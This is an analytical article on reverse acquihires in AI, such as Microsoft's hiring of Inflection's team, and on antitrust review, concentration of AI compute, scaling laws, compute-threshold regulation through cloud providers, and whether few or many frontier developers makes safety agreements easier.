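The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry in June 2024 into whether Microsoft had arranged the deal to avoid review. The inquiry has not led to any known action against the deal. In a letter to the US antitrust agencies, Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) mention that the inquiry opened but give no result. The National Association of Attorneys General discusses the deal in *Reverse Acquihires and Section 7's Predictive Framework*, published in September 2026, and reports no enforcement action either.

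### Later deals

Most of the terms below come from the senators' letter. The figure for Adept's staff comes from the American Action Forum, and the Poolside terms come from The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*.

| Deal | Date | Price | Staff who moved | Licence or stake | US agencies' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | Undisclosed | Founders and about 66% of employees | Licence | Informal FTC inquiry |
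| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | Undisclosed | Co-founders and other staff | Licence | Justice Department inquiry |
| Meta and Scale AI | June 2025 | $14.3 billion | Chief executive and other leading staff | 49% stake | No specific inquiry known |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Chief executive, a co-founder and research staff | Non-exclusive licence | No specific inquiry known |
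| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $20 billion | Chief executive, president and other staff | Non-exclusive licence | Justice Department inquiry |
| Nvidia and Poolside | 2026 | $6 billion | 109 people | Licence | No specific inquiry known |

The start-ups fared differently after these deals. Another company, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf within weeks. Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, cut 200 jobs and ended work with 500 contractors. Google, its largest customer, left because it now regarded Scale as part of a competitor.

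The Groq deal raises a more serious competition question than Inflection did, because Nvidia already dominates chips for training AI and Groq designed chips for inference. Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Jensen Huang that the deal would give Nvidia "all of Groq's assets" and looked like an attempt to escape antitrust scrutiny. Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia's acqui-hire of Groq* reports that the companies did not file the deal for review. The Free Press Journal's *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing Deal With Groq* reports that the Justice Department began its inquiry soon after the announcement. Nvidia can answer that the licence is non-exclusive and that Groq still exists, but The Next Web points out that both can be true of a company that can no longer compete as it did before.

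### Current policy

US law requires companies to notify the agencies of mergers above a certain size ($133.9 million in 2026) and usually to wait 30 days before completing them. The duty covers purchases of shares and assets. It does not cover hiring people, and lawyers generally treat a licence as an asset purchase only if it is exclusive. However, if companies use a device to avoid the duty to notify, a federal rule lets the agencies disregard it and look at the substance of the transaction.

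The agencies can also challenge a deal that the companies did not have to report to them. Bloomberg Government's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026) reports that FTC commissioner Mark Meador made this point about talent deals in January 2026 and warned companies against "creative deal structures". The next day the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was beginning to examine such deals, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026).

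In the UK, the Inflection decision established that the CMA may treat the hiring of a team as a merger. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has since added a size test, which applies when one company has at least a third of a UK market and more than £350 million in UK turnover, and the other has a link to the UK. The two companies do not have to offer the same service.

The EU's position depends more on national law. Since the Illumina/Grail ruling, the Commission can accept a referral of a deal below its own thresholds only from a country that has the power to review that deal. ACM has asked for a "call-in power", which would let it select small deals that look harmful and either review them itself or refer them to the Commission.

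### Did these deals evade merger review?

In Europe, the form of the Inflection deal made little difference. A full purchase would also have fallen below the EU and German merger review thresholds, because Inflection had low revenue and few German users. In the United States, an ordinary purchase for $650 million would have required notification and a waiting period. Microsoft and Inflection signed a letter of intent on 1 March 2024 and announced the deal 18 days later.

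That makes the charge of evasion plausible, but the federal rule depends on purpose, and companies can have other reasons for this structure. One believable reason is that Microsoft didn't want a second chatbot. Another is speed, since key engineers might leave during a long review, although much of the speed comes from having no review.

Making offers to an entire company, licensing its technology and paying its shareholders not to sue goes beyond ordinary recruitment. Authorities can review such a deal without restricting anyone who resigns and takes a job elsewhere. The usual defence of these deals is that people are free to change jobs. Microsoft told the CMA that recruiting from other companies is part of a competitive labour market, and a rule that trapped engineers in a failing start-up would harm them.

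Defenders also argue that start-ups need a way to exit if they cannot pay for ever larger models. Microsoft said that subscriptions to Pi were unlikely to fund Inflection's model development, and the CMA agreed that the company faced serious difficulties. This is a good argument for approving a deal, but a weaker one for exempting it from review. US courts can already consider a company's weak prospects when they review a merger. The National Association of Attorneys General explains that in *General Dynamics* the Supreme Court let a merging company show that the coal producer it had acquired was a weaker future competitor than its past sales suggested.

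The association adds that the opposite mistake is possible with start-ups, whose current sales may understate what they could become. It also acknowledges that licences and hiring can speed up innovation, so a deal of this kind is not harmful in itself. But markets change while regulators wait for proof. The FTC sued Meta years after it bought Instagram and WhatsApp, when nobody could establish what Instagram would have become on its own. The FTC lost because the court found that Meta's services had by then converged with TikTok and YouTube.

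## Who controlled the chips and the laboratories by late 2026

Inflection was building a cluster of 22,000 H100s with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave when Microsoft hired its staff. It had trained its Inflection-2 model on 5,000 H100s in 2023 and planned to train a larger one on the full cluster. That plan ended when the team left. The CMA recorded that Microsoft gained access to Inflection's clusters. Microsoft later trained its own model on about 15,000 H100s, according to the technical notes *MAI-1*. It is unclear whether those chips included Inflection's.

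### Inflection and the scaling laws

In *The fall of Inflection makes me more skeptical of "scaling laws"*, published in Understanding AI the week of the deal, the journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote that all of Inflection's money and hardware had not saved the company.

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that predict how a model's errors shrink as its developer adds compute, data and parameters. The best-known early set comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), whose first author, Jared Kaplan, went on to co-found Anthropic. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text. If data and model size grow in step with compute *C*, then

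loss ∝ *C*^(−0.05).

Training on 22,000 GPUs instead of 5,000 for the same length of time multiplies compute by 4.4, which lowers the loss by about 7%. The formula does not predict whether people will use the chatbot.

Inflection's models seem to have been about as good as its compute would suggest. The company reported that Inflection-2.5, released two weeks before the deal, came close to GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. Its problem was the weak commercial position that the CMA had described. It had few users, strong rivals and too little income to pay for the next model. It also did not have more compute than the leaders. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023. Inflection's complete cluster would have been about a fifth of that. Its fall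 is therefore weak evidence against scaling laws, but it does strongly suggest that a company needs more than a large order of chips to be viable.

Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 further support Lee's doubts. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Inflection's planned cluster, running at 40% of its peak speed, could have done that many calculations in about 133 days. In this narrow sense, the hardware for a frontier model of 2026 was already on order in 2023, but nobody yet knew how to use it so well.

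But Kaplan also thinks compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two statements are consistent because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, most of which never become a product. Anthropic's estimated compute at the end of 2025 was 54 times that of Inflection's planned cluster.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this process:

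software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI tools double what researchers get done and compute stays fixed, progress speeds up by only 46%, because researchers have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Doubling compute as well doubles progress. The evaluation group METR had attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half. The exponents used in these estimates are assumptions, though Tadepalli maintains that the main result does not depend on them. By this reasoning, a start-up with one good cluster could train a competitive model once, but would struggle to keep up with companies that can test many more ideas.

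### Suleyman's laboratory at Microsoft

The people hired from Inflection first ran Microsoft's consumer products, especially Copilot. In August 2025 their division announced two models of its own. Suleyman told Albergotti that a company of Microsoft's size had to be able "to create the strongest models in the world" (*Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*, 2025).

Microsoft renegotiated its contract with OpenAI that autumn and announced a superintelligence team under Suleyman in November. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported that Karén Simonyan, his chief scientist since Inflection, would move to the new work. Suleyman told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft was now free to pursue superintelligence itself while still working closely with OpenAI.

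Windows Central's *Microsoft’s latest AI hire frees Mustafa Suleyman to chase superintelligence* reports that in March 2026 Microsoft reorganised Copilot and hired Ali Farhadi, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, to work under Suleyman. By August Farhadi was running the superintelligence team. In GeekWire's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026), he describes a more commercial purpose than the team's name suggests. He wants good general models and cheaper specialised ones, such as a healthcare model built with the Mayo Clinic. When asked about artificial general intelligence, he said he did not understand what it meant.

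Microsoft's models have grown quickly. *MAI-1* describes MAI-Base-1, which has a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active for any one token. Microsoft trained it on 8,192 Blackwell GPUs, and the main phase covered 30 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six FLOPs per active parameter per token, so that phase used about

6 × (35 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Its successor, MAI-Base-2, took 38 days to train on 16,000 Blackwell GPUs, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, that is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or about eight times the compute used for its predecessor.

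In October 2026 Suleyman told employees that MAI-Base-2 beat the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a quarter of the training compute, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *微软AI负责人* (2026), citing Business Insider. In November he claimed only to be "in the same ballpark" as GPT-5.6 Sol, and publicly gave MAI-Base-2's score on OpenAI's own test of text prediction, where lower is better. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) compares that score, 0.819, with about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's newest models.

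Both comparisons concern base models, which have not yet had the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code, solve problems and act as an assistant. Kaplan notes that the loss does not measure this second stage, so Microsoft could match OpenAI on the test and still have a weaker product. Early in 2026, Epoch AI judged that Google's and Meta's in-house laboratories were much more advanced than Microsoft's.

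Suleyman was still chief executive of Microsoft AI on 7 December 2026, when he told an audience that Microsoft deliberately stays two or three months behind the frontier because being at the front costs so much. Lichtenberg (2026) quotes the remark in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*. The remark is hard to reconcile with his ambition of 2025, and a laboratory that was behind for any other reason could give the same explanation. Still, with Microsoft's much greater wealth behind him, Suleyman has built roughly what he was trying to build at Inflection.

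Inflection continued under a new chief executive, Sean White, and sold AI to businesses. In late 2024 White told TechCrunch that the company would no longer compete to build the next generation of models. Inflection's promises to handle frontier models safely mean little now that it has stopped building such models, so what happened to those commitments at Microsoft matters more.

In July 2023 Inflection and Microsoft were among seven companies that gave the White House voluntary commitments to test models before release, protect their weights and share information about risks. The team Microsoft hired therefore moved from one signatory to another. Both companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and Microsoft published a Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025. In September 2026 Microsoft opened a public consultation on a code of conduct for its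 own models, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). Microsoft did not carry over Inflection's policies as such.

### Who owns the compute

Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion on 17 November 2026, double that of a year earlier, with about 93% from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct*. Nvidia's chips provided more than 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales from early 2026.

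Google is the main exception. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds about 25% of all AI compute sold since 2022, and that around three quarters of this runs on Google's own chips, called TPUs. Google's TPUs therefore make up about 19% of the total. Amazon and Microsoft also design AI chips. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* reports a 1.4-fold gain in efficiency from Microsoft's Maia 200 when engineers design models and the chip together. Huawei is the leading Chinese supplier, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including their Nvidia chips but excluding smuggled chips.

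Rival chips weaken Nvidia's position but do not spread compute more widely, because the companies that design most of them are also the largest owners of data centres. Epoch AI calculates that the share of AI compute held by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

The laboratories look less dominant as users of chips than the cloud companies do as owners. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, in H100 equivalents, and the information on suppliers comes from its *AI Chip Owners*.

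| Laboratory | Compute used | 90% interval | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta, with some rented |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its own data centres |

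Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI accounts for 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute, and that all five laboratories together probably account for less than half. Much of the rest serves other cloud customers or runs products such as advertising and recommendation systems.

Anthropic is the best counterexample to the idea that the largest technology companies would absorb every serious start-up. It had no parent company, and by 2026 its models were among the most capable available. But it rented nearly all its compute from companies that build competing models, and by September 2026 it was also renting from SpaceX. So a new laboratory can grow without being bought, provided that one of a few cloud companies will sell it capacity. By hiring Inflection's team for its own laboratory, Microsoft removed a small competitor and later gained the means to compete with OpenAI, in which it holds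 a stake possibly worth more than $100 billion.

### Cloud companies as intermediaries for regulators

Concentrated ownership means governments have only a few companies to monitor. Issue 56 of the newsletter quoted Tim Fist on *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper he had just published with Lennart Heim and other colleagues. The paper proposes that cloud companies act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks do when they check customers for money laundering. Cloud companies would secure the models they host, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers report, and cut off customers who break the law.

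A cloud company can do some of this without reading anyone's data. It knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and from that it can estimate the largest training run the customer could have carried out:

total FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, and 40% is a reasonable value for a large run. For 10,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, 10^26 FLOP takes

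10^26 / (10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 2.53 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 293 days. For 10,000 B200s it takes about 129 days. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have done it in under two days, had OpenAI stopped everything else.

Laws use such totals as thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer then has to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and counts later fine-tuning. President Biden's executive order of 2023 set the same figure at the federal level but required developers only to report. President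 Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The scheme suits OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent their computing power. It works less well for Google and Meta, which supply their own and would have to report on themselves. Even a separate supplier may have invested in the developer, as Microsoft has in OpenAI. A developer could also split a training run between several cloud providers, each of which would see only its own part.

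A cheaper workaround is to use less compute. About 3,200 of the GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 racks can perform 10^26 FLOP in a year. They fill 44 racks, which would cost around $170 million at the 2025 price of $3.9 million per rack, including networking and storage. Many companies and most governments can afford that.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Some of these plans would let developers publish their algorithms, on the assumption that only monitored clusters are large enough to use them. If frontier models need less than 10^26 FLOP, smaller, unmonitored clusters may be large enough already or soon. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic had said *most* of the year's models, so its strongest may have needed more.

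Lowering the thresholds would catch more models, including many harmless ones, and legislators would have to keep lowering them as algorithms improved. Tadepalli's argument suggests instead restricting the total compute a company uses for research. Cloud companies can see how much compute a laboratory rents, and a cap on research compute would still constrain a company whose individual training runs needed little of it. But research is hard to separate from serving customers. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, and a supplier would need OpenAI's help to tell them apart.

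### Few developers or many

Having so few companies at the frontier may make it easier to sustain an agreement to limit dangerous development, because such an agreement fails if one important party breaks it. Suppose that each developer has a 95% chance of keeping its word for a year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do so is 77% with five developers, but only 36% with twenty. Real companies do not act independently, and one defection may provoke others, which makes a large group even more fragile.

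Events in late 2026 gave this view some support. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of OpenAI's models over time and proposed common limits that no laboratory would cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Suleyman published Microsoft's figure the same day, and Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on 4 December. An industry of fifty comparable laboratories would be unlikely to have responded so quickly. However, the three companies only exchanged data, and Kaplan saw drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit.

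The opposing worry is that three or four companies could control systems that can do most intellectual work. Their executives, or a government that controls those companies, could then gain an advantage that no election or competitor could reverse. Customers would have few alternatives, and outside researchers would depend on the companies for access. Having more developers also gives the public more chances to discover that one of them is wrong about safety.

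Mowshowitz, discussing this choice with Cognitive Revolution in August 2026, found both options frightening and said, "None of these decisions are good." If one group leads by a wide margin, it can be careful, since no ruthless competitor will overtake it, and it can keep AI out of some areas of life. But that group then decides for everyone. With many competing developers, no one is in charge, and competition pushes each of them to hand more decisions to AI until people no longer matter economically. He thinks people tend to choose according to which danger they understand, and that those who reject concentrated power end up hoping superintelligence isn't real, because they have also ruled out the solutions to the other problem.

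This is a fair criticism of both camps, but it treats several choices as one. A country can let many companies sell AI and still allow only a few, under close inspection, to train the most capable systems. Mowshowitz's own proposals lean that way. He wants limits on training runs and on the compute available to unreleased models, because he most fears a cycle in which each model trains the next inside a laboratory. Delaying public releases would not stop that cycle, and would widen the gap between what a company has and what outsiders know about. He asks people who object to any slowdown to imagine being offered, in 2020, models three months behind the frontier in exchange for a much lower risk of catastrophe. That is about how far behind Suleyman says Microsoft already operates.

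He thinks the easiest first step is a waiver from antitrust law that would let laboratories talk to each other, test each other's models and make safety agreements. This would give the companies some of the advantages of a merger while they stayed independent. Competition authorities have reason to be wary, because companies allowed to agree to hold back a model could use the same meetings to agree on prices or on whom to supply. The waiver could cover only safety testing and limits on development, and a regulator could attend the meetings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a related safeguard, in which outside evaluators would work inside each laboratory with the same access as an employee. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses this proposal in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.
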